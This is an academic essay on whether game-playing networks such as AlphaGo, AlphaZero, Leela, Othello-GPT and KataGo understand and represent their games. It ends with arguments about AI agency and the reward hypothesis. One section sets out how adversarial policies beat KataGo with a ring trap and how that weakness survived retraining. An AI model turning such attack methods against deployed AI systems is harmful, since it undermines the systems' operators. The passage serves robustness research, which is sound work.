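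### What a stone means

One might object that AlphaGo's inputs mean nothing to it because they are grids of numbers, which is a version of the symbol grounding problem. Lyre replies by distinguishing reference from functional role. The word "tree" refers to trees, and we can't learn this from the rules of grammar. A knight in chess refers to nothing outside the game, and is a knight because it differs from the other pieces and can move in a particular way. Go stones also have a role in the game and no outside reference, so a system that grasps their role may have grasped all their meaning.

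Lyre contrasts Go with Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a racket to knock down a wall. DeepMind's Atari program played Breakout extremely well, but it had no contact with real balls or walls, so it may have lacked something that human players bring to the game. A Go program lacks nothing comparable.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AlphaGo cannot understand Go because it has no contact with the world, but it does not establish that AlphaGo has grasped the stones' role. Programmers supplied the rules, so AlphaGo's legal moves are no evidence of understanding. A person can also learn the rules in ten minutes and still understand very little about Go. Good players know which groups of stones are safe, which areas each side is likely to hold, and when to abandon a local fight for a bigger gain elsewhere. If a stone's role includes all this, we have to find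 out whether AlphaGo grasped it. Lyre suggests looking inside such networks for stable patterns that work like concepts, and researchers have since done this with AlphaZero.

Lyre also raises an objection to his own argument, based on a thought experiment of Wittgenstein's. A god creates an exact copy of part of England, which exists for only two minutes, and someone there makes the same marks on paper as an English mathematician doing a calculation. Lyre reads Wittgenstein as saying that this person is not calculating, because calculation requires an established practice in which people can correct one another. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo does not play Go, because it does not belong to the community that maintains the game. Lyre considers this view radical and controversial and, for practical purposes, accepts that programmers can give a machine the rules.

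The objection seems weaker for AlphaGo than for the two-minute mathematician. AlphaGo played in a public match with a referee and an established opponent, and professionals have studied its games ever since. However, AlphaGo could not dispute a ruling or agree to change a rule. If playing Go requires these abilities, AlphaGo did not play it, but we could infer little from that about how well it understood the positions on the board.

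### Insight in birds and programs

Psychologists who study animals also have to judge abilities from behaviour, without assuming that other minds work like ours. Halina applies their standards to AlphaGo. In one of their experiments, food hung from a perch on a string too long for a bird to pull up in one go. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then suddenly pulled up a length of it, held it down with a foot and reached for the next length. It completed 30 such steps without an error on its first trial.

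Psychologists call it insight when a complete solution appears without trial and error. Many attribute insight to the ability to simulate actions before trying them and the ability to understand general properties of objects, such as weight or rigidity, well enough to use them in new situations. Psychologists also try to rule out simpler explanations. In 2002 a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later found that these crows naturally make hooked tools, so Betty may have been following an inherited routine.

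Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the ability to simulate. Its search can test a move without playing it in the game, and the exploration bonus leads it to try moves that the policy network does not recommend. The search involves a lot of trial and error, but so does mental simulation, whose advantage is that mistakes do no harm. A more serious difference is that programmers gave AlphaGo an exact copy of the rules, whereas the raven had to know or work out what happens when it lets go of a string. Deep Blue also tested moves before playing them, so simulation does not distinguish AlphaGo from its predecessor.

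AlphaGo clearly lacks the second ability. Its policy network receives only 48 grids of 19 by 19 numbers, which describe such things as the colour of the stones and how many empty points lie next to them. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. Human players can usually adapt to a small rule change like this, but AlphaGo cannot play the variant successfully. Programmers could change the scoring of the quick games in its search, but the value network would still estimate who was winning under the old rules.

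Some of this limitation comes from how DeepMind trained AlphaGo. KataGo trained on several board sizes and scoring rules, and it can switch between them. But that does not show that it could adapt to a rule that was not in its training.

Someone might understand Go without understanding anything else. Halina asks whether AlphaGo has the kind of insight found in animals. General knowledge of objects is relevant to that question, but less so to whether AlphaGo understands Go. The variants are relevant to both questions. A player who knows that corners matter because the edges of the board partly surround them can start to work out what will change if corners are worth more.

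Halina still thinks AlphaGo deserves to be called creative. The philosopher Margaret Boden uses "transformational creativity" for work that changes the space of ideas in which a group thinks about a problem. Go players have a proverb that the second line is the route to defeat, but AlphaGo sometimes plays there repeatedly. Players also learn joseki, sequences of moves considered fair to both sides, but AlphaGo often breaks these off early to play elsewhere.

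Such proverbs and sequences help people learn, but Halina suggests they can also cause functional fixedness, a difficulty in seeing new uses for familiar things. In the classic demonstration, people have to attach a candle to a wall, and few think to use the box the drawing pins came in as a shelf. AlphaGo's priors came from human games, so they contained some of the same habits in numerical form. The exploration bonus let the search get past them.

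AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games. According to Silver, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, over 40 days of training it rediscovered the joseki (standard sequences of moves) that people play, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professionals now study these new sequences. By Boden's definition, some of the credit for the transformation belongs to these players, because they had to work out what to learn from the program's moves.

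### Why AlphaGo seemed human

Like Lee, newspapers in China and the United States described AlphaGo in human terms. Carchidi (2022), in *Do submarines swim?*, blames a habit that the linguist Noam Chomsky calls methodological dualism, or studying the mind by standards that nobody would accept for the rest of the body. For example, nobody thinks dogs learn their keen sense of smell or children learn to have an immune system, but many people insist that all human mental abilities must be learned.

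According to Carchidi, people with this habit overlook the inborn structure that makes human intelligence distinctive. This leaves them with only a vague idea of intelligence, which they apply to any machine that does something impressive. When they watched AlphaGo beat Lee, they saw human strategy in its play and expected the same methods to lead to general intelligence. Carchidi compares the impression that move 37 was intelligent to the impression that the sun goes round the Earth.

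Carchidi does not provide evidence that people who hold these assumptions were more likely to humanise AlphaGo. A simpler explanation is that everyone who played Go at that level until 2016 was human, so the only words for describing such play were ones that people had developed for each other. Carchidi mentions that Kasparov thought only a human could have made one of Deep Blue's moves in 1997, although that program owed little to learning. This example supports his warning that even an expert's impression of a mind is poor evidence. But it does not show that AlphaGo lacked understanding, since people can form a true belief for bad reasons.

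### Different meanings of "understand"

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues propose a framework for disputes like this one. They ask people to specify which system they mean, what it is supposed to understand, and what understanding consists of. On model-based accounts, understanding consists of having the right internal representations or algorithms, while on ability-based accounts it consists of being able to do the right things. Either kind of account can add a requirement about the system's history or conscious experience.

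They illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements. EQUATION calculates

d = ½gt²,

where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance. Someone who equates understanding with test scores will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone with a model-based account will prefer EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time.

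An ability-based account can also favour EQUATION if it includes performance on new cases. Suppose LOOK-UP has entries for one second (4.9 metres) and two seconds (19.6 metres). For 1.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 11.0 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer. The two versions of AlphaGo's value network differ in a similar but less extreme way. The version that memorised games had the lower error on its own training data, but the other version was much better on new positions.

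The framework helps to show that Lyre and Halina are often answering different questions:

| What "understanding Go" requires | Does AlphaGo have it? |
|---|---|
| Playing well in new positions | Yes |
| Playing well when the rules change slightly | No |
| Internal states that represent groups, safety, territory and so on | We cannot tell from its results |
| Having learned from games | Yes |
| Taking part in the social practice of Go | Only in a limited sense |
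| Conscious experience | Nobody has an accepted way to find out |

Lyre's suggestion that functional role may be all there is to grasp is a model-based account of what the pieces mean. His emphasis on self-learning and the objection from social practice both add a requirement about history. Halina's criterion of simulation concerns what happens inside the system, while the criterion of general understanding mostly concerns what the system can do, and covers far more than Go. Lyre can therefore say that AlphaGo grasps the meaning of a stone without contradicting Halina's claim that it lacks general understanding.

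Some disagreement would remain even if everyone defined their terms. Both accounts require evidence beyond a list of wins. Chen and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to say that someone who regularly misapplied Newton's law of gravitation understood it, even if scientists found the law encoded in their brain. But a finite number of successes never establishes exactly which ability a system has, and looking inside the system can help settle that.

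### Beyond a single game

AlphaGo failed Halina's second test because it could not apply what it had learned outside Go. AlphaZero learned three games, but programmers had to train it separately for each. By contrast, a single leading model of 2026 can write software, translate and prove theorems without any change to its weights.

A model can succeed at a wide range of tasks without meeting Halina's criterion, because it may have seen very similar tasks in training. Psychologists avoid this problem by testing animals on unfamiliar tasks, but developers train general models on so much text that such tasks are hard to find. Chen and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. When a person scores this well, we can reasonably infer that they will cope with new legal problems. The same score is weaker evidence about a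 model, which may have reached it in a different way.

Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that even leading models can do well on common tests but struggle when the questions change slightly. This resembles AlphaGo's trouble with variants of Go. But models change quickly, so researchers have to repeat such tests on each new model.

It can also be unclear which system deserves credit for a solution. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from a distributed system, which can also include people and tools. If a mathematician guides a model towards a proof, the proof is good evidence of what the two can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

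Halina's second criterion combines breadth with the ability to find new solutions, and a system can have much more of one than the other. AlphaGo found new ideas in one narrow domain, partly because its search could try moves that had looked unpromising. A general model could have the breadth that AlphaGo lacked and still fail the criterion if it only applied familiar solutions to familiar kinds of problem.

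A fair test needs a problem that cannot have been in the training data. Researchers could invent a board game, give a general model the rules, and see how well it plays before any practice. They could then change one rule, as Tibetan Go does, and see whether the model adjusts its strategy correctly.

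## What do game-playing networks represent about their games?

AlphaGo's victories could not show whether it internally represented groups, safety or territory. Researchers have since looked for such representations in networks trained on chess, Othello and Go. Board games suit this work because a computer can calculate many facts about any position, such as which moves are legal or whether a player can capture a queen. Researchers can then compare these facts with the network's activations.

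### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it cannot have copied chess concepts from people. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in its network (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021).

They counted any rule that assigns a number to a position as a concept. A simple one is whether the player to move still has both bishops. More complicated ones came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose programmers had written formulas for such things as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own. They then ran positions from 100,000 human games through AlphaZero's network and trained a probe for each concept, of the form

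concept ≈ w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the z's are the 16,384 activations of one layer. A penalty kept most of the w's at zero. They kept the probes this simple because a powerful probe could work out the concept by itself, even if the network had not.

They repeated this for every layer at many points in a million-step training run. Early in training, the probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. By 64,000 steps, probes on the tenth layer predicted it with an R² above 0.75. Probes for many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results. But the probes never found some concepts, many of them about pawns.

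As a control, McGrath and colleagues trained probes directly on the network's input. The input already describes the whole position, so the layers can only make that information easier to read. If a simple probe does better on the tenth layer than on the input, the network has done some of the calculation. For example, probes for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate improved from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network takes account of at least one future move without the tree search that AlphaZero normally adds.

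Probing does not show that later layers use the concepts to choose moves. A probe for king safety might also be detecting only whether the king has castled. Testing the probe on new games would not reveal this, because castling and king safety are correlated in those games too.

Interventions could help, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if an attacked queen is shielding its king, editing the position to move the queen to safety also puts the king in check. We could edit the activations instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, and its output may then mean little.

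The probes' largest errors suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation, though closely related to Stockfish's, also differs from it systematically. The most extreme errors included 12 positions that the probe rated as much better for White than Stockfish's formula did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays them out before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network has to evaluate positions where these captures are still available, so including them would make its evaluations more accurate.

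### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can only find concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have, then tried to teach those concepts to people.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction v in a layer's activations, and that a position has more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. To find v without naming the concept first, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected. They required

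v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every move along the lines, and looked for a v with as few non-zero entries as possible. Suppose a layer has three activations. Over two moves they are (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 1) in the preferred line, and (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1) in the rejected one. Only the second activation differs, so v = (0, 1, 0) is enough. It measures something that the preferred plan has more of, which might be control of space or an idea without a name.

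Many directions found this way apply to only one position or represent something people already know. To focus on advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, and then filtered the directions in two ways.

The researchers filtered the concepts partly by whether they could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that rarely made the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating a concept. They then trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest, to see whether this improved it more than training on random positions did. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

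Schut and colleagues also filtered the concepts for novelty. They collected the network's activations for 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 survived both filters.

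They also tested whether such directions affect AlphaZero's play. When they pushed the activations along the direction for a known strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The earlier probes lacked this kind of evidence, although the test used concepts that people already had.

Four grandmasters then took part in the study, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

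| Grandmaster | Puzzles at each stage | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated to a square it could have reached immediately. This seemingly wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defences around Black's king and makes a later queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the second square. The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, then two of the four new ones.

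All four players improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so a player could improve by learning to guess AlphaZero's style. At least one player found AlphaZero's move in a first-stage puzzle but missed its move in a new puzzle on the same concept.

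It is also uncertain how new the concepts are. The filter measured novelty in AlphaZero's activations, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already knew about provoking a pawn. They think the novelty lies more in how AlphaZero combines ideas and when it applies them. The study is reasonable evidence that strong players can learn something from the network, but it is too small to show how much they can learn, or whether they acquired the concepts that the directions represent.

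### Does Leela look ahead?

Chess programs such as AlphaZero look ahead using a search that programmers wrote. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network can also learn to look ahead internally. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, with its search switched off. Its policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can intervene on the activations for one square at a time.

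Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it might already store information about the rook's move on h4.

For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changed the stronger network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then made interchange interventions on the stronger network, replacing one square's activations with those from the altered board. In the tenth layer, doing this to the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. They excluded the altered square and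 the destination of the first move, which matter for obvious reasons. The most sensitive of the remaining squares in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55, which would turn 50% into about 37%.

They also found how some of this information travels. A transformer's attention heads copy information between positions, which in this case are squares. One head in the twelfth layer often copied information from the destination of the third move to the destination of the first. Blocking this single connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

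A probe trained to predict where the third move would land was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This result and the interventions on the same squares suggest that the network uses information about the third move.

These results apply to a selected set of puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they did not test whether it compares several lines of play, as a search algorithm would.

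Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, took up this question and also studied longer lines. Probes could predict the destinations of the fifth and seventh moves (counting both players' moves), although for the seventh they did only somewhat better than probes on a random network. Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Disrupting the square for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to begin the other line. We would expect this if the network were comparing the two lines.

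Cruz cautions that these experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network might have learned that a knight sacrifice is good when a rook can reach a square near a trapped king. The square h4 would then matter as part of a pattern in the present position, not as a step in a planned sequence of moves. Different attention heads matter in puzzles that end in checkmate and in those that don't, which fits this explanation. But the same head often handles the third, fifth and seventh moves in a similar way, and this is harder to explain with a separate pattern for each situation. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where memorised patterns should be less useful.

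The network has internal states that carry information about likely future moves, and these states affect which move it chooses. On a theory like Shea's, that is enough for them to count as representations, whether or not we call the process planning.

### An Othello board from a list of moves

AlphaZero and Leela receive the position as input. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, tested whether a network would work out the position without being given it. The experiment used Othello, which is played on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a black or white disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move is legal only if it traps at least one disc, so legality can depend on discs that have changed colour many times.

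Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the list of earlier moves. It received only a name for each square, with no rules or picture of the board. More than 99% of its predictions were legal, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have memorised them.

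At first, only non-linear probes, which are more powerful than those used on AlphaZero, could read the contents of each square from the activations. This left some doubt about whether the network or the probe was working out the board. Neel Nanda and colleagues resolved much of that doubt in 2023. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the network classifies discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

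Linear probes had struggled to recover the colour of discs because the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. To work out the colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is by an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute. When researchers trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, the probes worked well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same code even in a network with one layer. The code suits the task because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

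The network also uses this code to make its predictions. Suppose a row reads empty, yours, yours, empty. The player cannot move to the left-hand square, because they have no disc at the other end to trap the two in between. If we edit the activations so that the right-hand square reads "mine", the move becomes legal on the edited board, and the network should start to predict it if it uses that board. Nanda and colleagues made edits of this kind, and the network's predictions changed accordingly.

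*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares finding a representation of the board inside a language model trained on Othello to finding that a bird that calls out legal moves has laid out seeds in a grid matching the board. We would conclude that the bird was keeping track of the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found similar evidence in other language models trained on Othello.

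But a network can keep track of the board without a general grasp of the rules. Since 2024, some researchers have argued that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules, such as "if the last move was on A4, the opponent held B4, and C4 is mine, then B4 is now mine". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* supports part of this view. Short rules about particular squares accurately described about half of the units in one layer, and disabling the units that matched a given pattern made the network worse at predicting legal moves in that pattern.

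These local rules are compatible with the evidence that the network represents the board, because they may be how it works out which squares are "mine" and "yours". If so, the network represents the board but contains nothing that corresponds to the general rule about trapped lines, which people can state in one sentence. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), the network has to understand the game's dynamics, meaning how each move changes the board and which moves are legal. Local rules could capture these dynamics almost completely and still fail in a rare arrangement that none of them covers.

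Finding a board with a probe may also tell us less about how other networks choose their moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studied networks trained on lists of chess moves, and searched for sequences of legal moves that would lead them to predict an illegal one. If a network chose its moves using the board that a probe can read, most of its illegal moves should be legal on that board. In one kind of attack, the share that were legal on it ranged from 2% to 58%, depending on the network and its training games, and was usually well below half. The changes to the input that most affected the probe's reading were also almost unrelated to those that most affected the predicted move. These networks contained information about the board, but their choice of moves seems to have depended on it only loosely.

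### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Searching for failures has revealed even more in Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

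In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save its stones, and the attacker captures the entire ring.

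The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move in its tree search, a setting at which KataGo is stronger than any human player. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

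Even amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. An expert player on the team learned the trap by studying the attacker's games, then won 14 out of 15 games against a version of KataGo on a public server without a computer's help. Others have used the trap against programs trained by different teams, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, so the weakness is not specific to one set of weights.

### Why retraining did not remove the weakness

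From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations, using a slightly different version of the trap.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly, adapting the attacker to each one: KataGo's continued retraining, nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train, and a new Go program with a different kind of network.

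| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo after retraining, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo after retraining, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program based on a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. After the nine rounds, for example, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. But each defended program remained vulnerable to some version of the ring. In the new versions, the ring was larger or longer, or had a different group inside. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the versions in the same way, whereas the retrained networks seem to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues found another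 trap, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for no benefit. The attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations against the network from December 2023.

The transformer was a test of an explanation proposed by KataGo's developer. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information from neighbouring points. The network might judge a group by passing a count of eyes or empty points from stone to stone. This works for a chain with two ends, but in a ring the count can return to its starting point, so the network might count the same points again. If a ring has three empty points next to it and the count goes round twice, the total is six, and the ring looks much safer than it is.

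A transformer can combine information from distant points directly, so it has less need for such a method. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play to about the level of top human players, and it was still vulnerable, so convolution can't be the only cause. They suspect that self-play is a cause. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets an opponent that builds rings on purpose, so training rarely corrects its misjudgments of them.

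### What does KataGo get wrong?

We can describe KataGo's mistake in at least three ways: it wrongly represents the ring as alive, it has no concept of a living group, or it has a sound concept that does not cover rings. Tseng and colleagues say that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. This is a narrower claim than saying the programs have no concept of life, because a program could represent whether groups are alive without representing rings separately.

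KataGo probably has something like a concept of life. Strong players constantly have to judge which groups are safe, and KataGo beats all of them in ordinary games. In a discussion of the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer pointed out that it solves similar life-and-death problems when there is no large ring, and fails consistently when there is one. Someone might insist that a concept of life has to apply to groups of any shape. By that standard KataGo lacks the concept, but so might a beginner who can only recognise a few safe shapes.

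The idea of a sound concept with a gap fits the developer's observation well but the retraining less well. If only one kind of case were missing, enough examples should have filled the gap, but KataGo trained on many rings and still misjudged new ones. This suggests that something is wrong with how it judges groups in general, and that the fault rarely matters in ordinary games.

The remaining possibility is that KataGo falsely represents the doomed ring as alive. Teleosemantics supports this reading, and answers Fodor's disjunction problem here as it did for cows and grass. The problem is that KataGo's internal state could mean "alive or part of a ring", which would be true of the doomed ring. But representing doomed rings as alive did not help KataGo predict who would win, so the state's function is to indicate life, and it misrepresents the ring. The most likely explanation therefore seems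 to be that KataGo represents whether groups are alive, but works this out by a method that gives false answers for rings.

This explanation still depends on finding the state in question. Wang and colleagues found a promising place to look by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or broke it. KataGo's activations were similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 a few sets of units differed sharply. Retraining on the trap had changed the same units. This shows where the network responds to rings, but not whether those units represent life, the ring's shape or something else.

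Researchers could find out by training a probe to detect living groups in ordinary positions and then applying it to rings. If the false-representation account is right, the probe should classify a doomed ring as alive, and changing the internal state it detects to "dead" should make KataGo defend the ring, whatever its size or shape. If the probe gave no consistent result on rings, that would favour a gap. If changing the state had inconsistent effects even on ordinary groups, KataGo might have no single state for life. Researchers would probably miss the problem if they tested the probe only on human games, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero, because large rings are rare in those games.

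## Do trained systems have goals of their own?

KataGo may leave a doomed ring undefended because it represents the ring as alive, but this explanation assumes that it is trying to keep its stones. It seems more natural to attribute an aim to a Go program than to an image classifier, which raises the question of why.

### Actions and mere responses

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds the difference in how such programs learn. Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird eats some red pellets, likes them, and learns to peck whenever it sees one. On Dretske's theory, its pecking is an action because it meets three conditions:

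- An internal state of the bird correlates with red pellets.
- The bird has learned to peck when it is in that state.
- It learned this partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but an engineer set up that connection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection must come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin accepts the learning requirement, partly because thermostats and flowers that change colour in summer would otherwise count as agents.

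Butlin thinks the theory still counts too many things as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has activation patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to pursue anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, which is not an agent.

In supervised learning, the network's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, a program's choices affect the situations it meets later. Suppose a program faces two doors. The left door gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The right door gives nothing but leads to a room where the program can collect 10. Q-learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari program, estimates the value of each action a in each situation s:

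Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

This is temporal-difference learning applied to actions, and "max" selects the action with the highest estimate in the new situation. Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0. The first time the program takes the right door, the door's estimate stays at 0, but the estimate for collecting the reward in the room rises to 5. The second time, the door's estimate rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. This is higher than the left door's estimate can ever be, so the program now prefers the right door, even though taking that door has never itself produced a reward.

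Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental because the program produces an output for the sake of what that output makes possible later. Butlin counts a system as an agent only if it learned its responses through a process that is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs and promotes some kind of feedback over a whole series of steps.

| System | Agent? | Butlin's reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Atari program | Yes | It learned which actions lead to later rewards |
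| AlexNet | No | Its outputs do not affect its later inputs |
| A program that finds the best route on a map it was given | No | It does not learn |
| A program that learns which slot machine pays best | No | Its choices do not change the situation it faces |
| The Atari program after training has stopped | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| A network trained by supervised learning to copy the Atari program | No | Its own learning ignored the effects of its outputs |

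The last verdict is the hardest to accept, because the copy could make the same moves as the original in every situation, and someone watching them play could not tell which was the agent. Butlin accepts it, and the similar conclusion that Swampman would not be an agent at first. But a system's history matters for predicting what it will do next only because of the dispositions that history left behind.

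### Are language models agents?

When a language model trains on existing text, its prediction has no effect on which word comes next. Butlin therefore denies that models trained only in this way are agents. When these models are used, each word they produce becomes part of their next input, but they never learned to exploit this. They could learn to only if they trained on sequences in which their outputs affected later inputs, and had some way to evaluate those sequences.

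Reinforcement learning seems to supply both. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for answering a mathematics problem correctly. Like the right-hand door, a helpful equation earns nothing by itself, but training makes the model more likely to write it because of the answer it leads to.

But we could also treat the whole answer as a single output. The model would then resemble the program that learns which slot machine pays best, since nothing it writes changes the next problem. Butlin likewise counts the whole sentence as the output of translation programs that compare several possible sentences before choosing one. Butlin mentions language models tuned by reinforcement learning but does not say whether the tuning makes them agents.

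The answer is clearer for models trained to work in many steps, for example by running code, reading the error message and trying again. The error message depends on what the model wrote, so the model can learn to run a test to see the result. Such a model meets Butlin's conditions, at least for the behaviour produced by this training. Butlin thinks that systems become agents gradually, as the right kind of learning explains more of their outputs. A coding model could therefore act as an agent when it runs a test but only imitate human text when it apologises for a mistake.

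### The reward hypothesis

If such a system has a goal, an obvious candidate is reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single number that a system receives. This is the reward hypothesis. The sum usually gives less weight to later rewards, and is then the discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

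where r₁ is the next reward and γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the right-hand door has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 1 for the left. When outcomes are uncertain, the aim is to maximise the average return. Not every useful step has to be rewarding. In an example from Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, grinding coffee beans may bring no reward but still has value because it leads to a cup of coffee.

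Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, proved exactly when the hypothesis holds under one interpretation. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of everything a system observes and does, and between gambles on those histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

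- Completeness: given any two options, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
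- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The factor can depend on the experience but not on the two histories.

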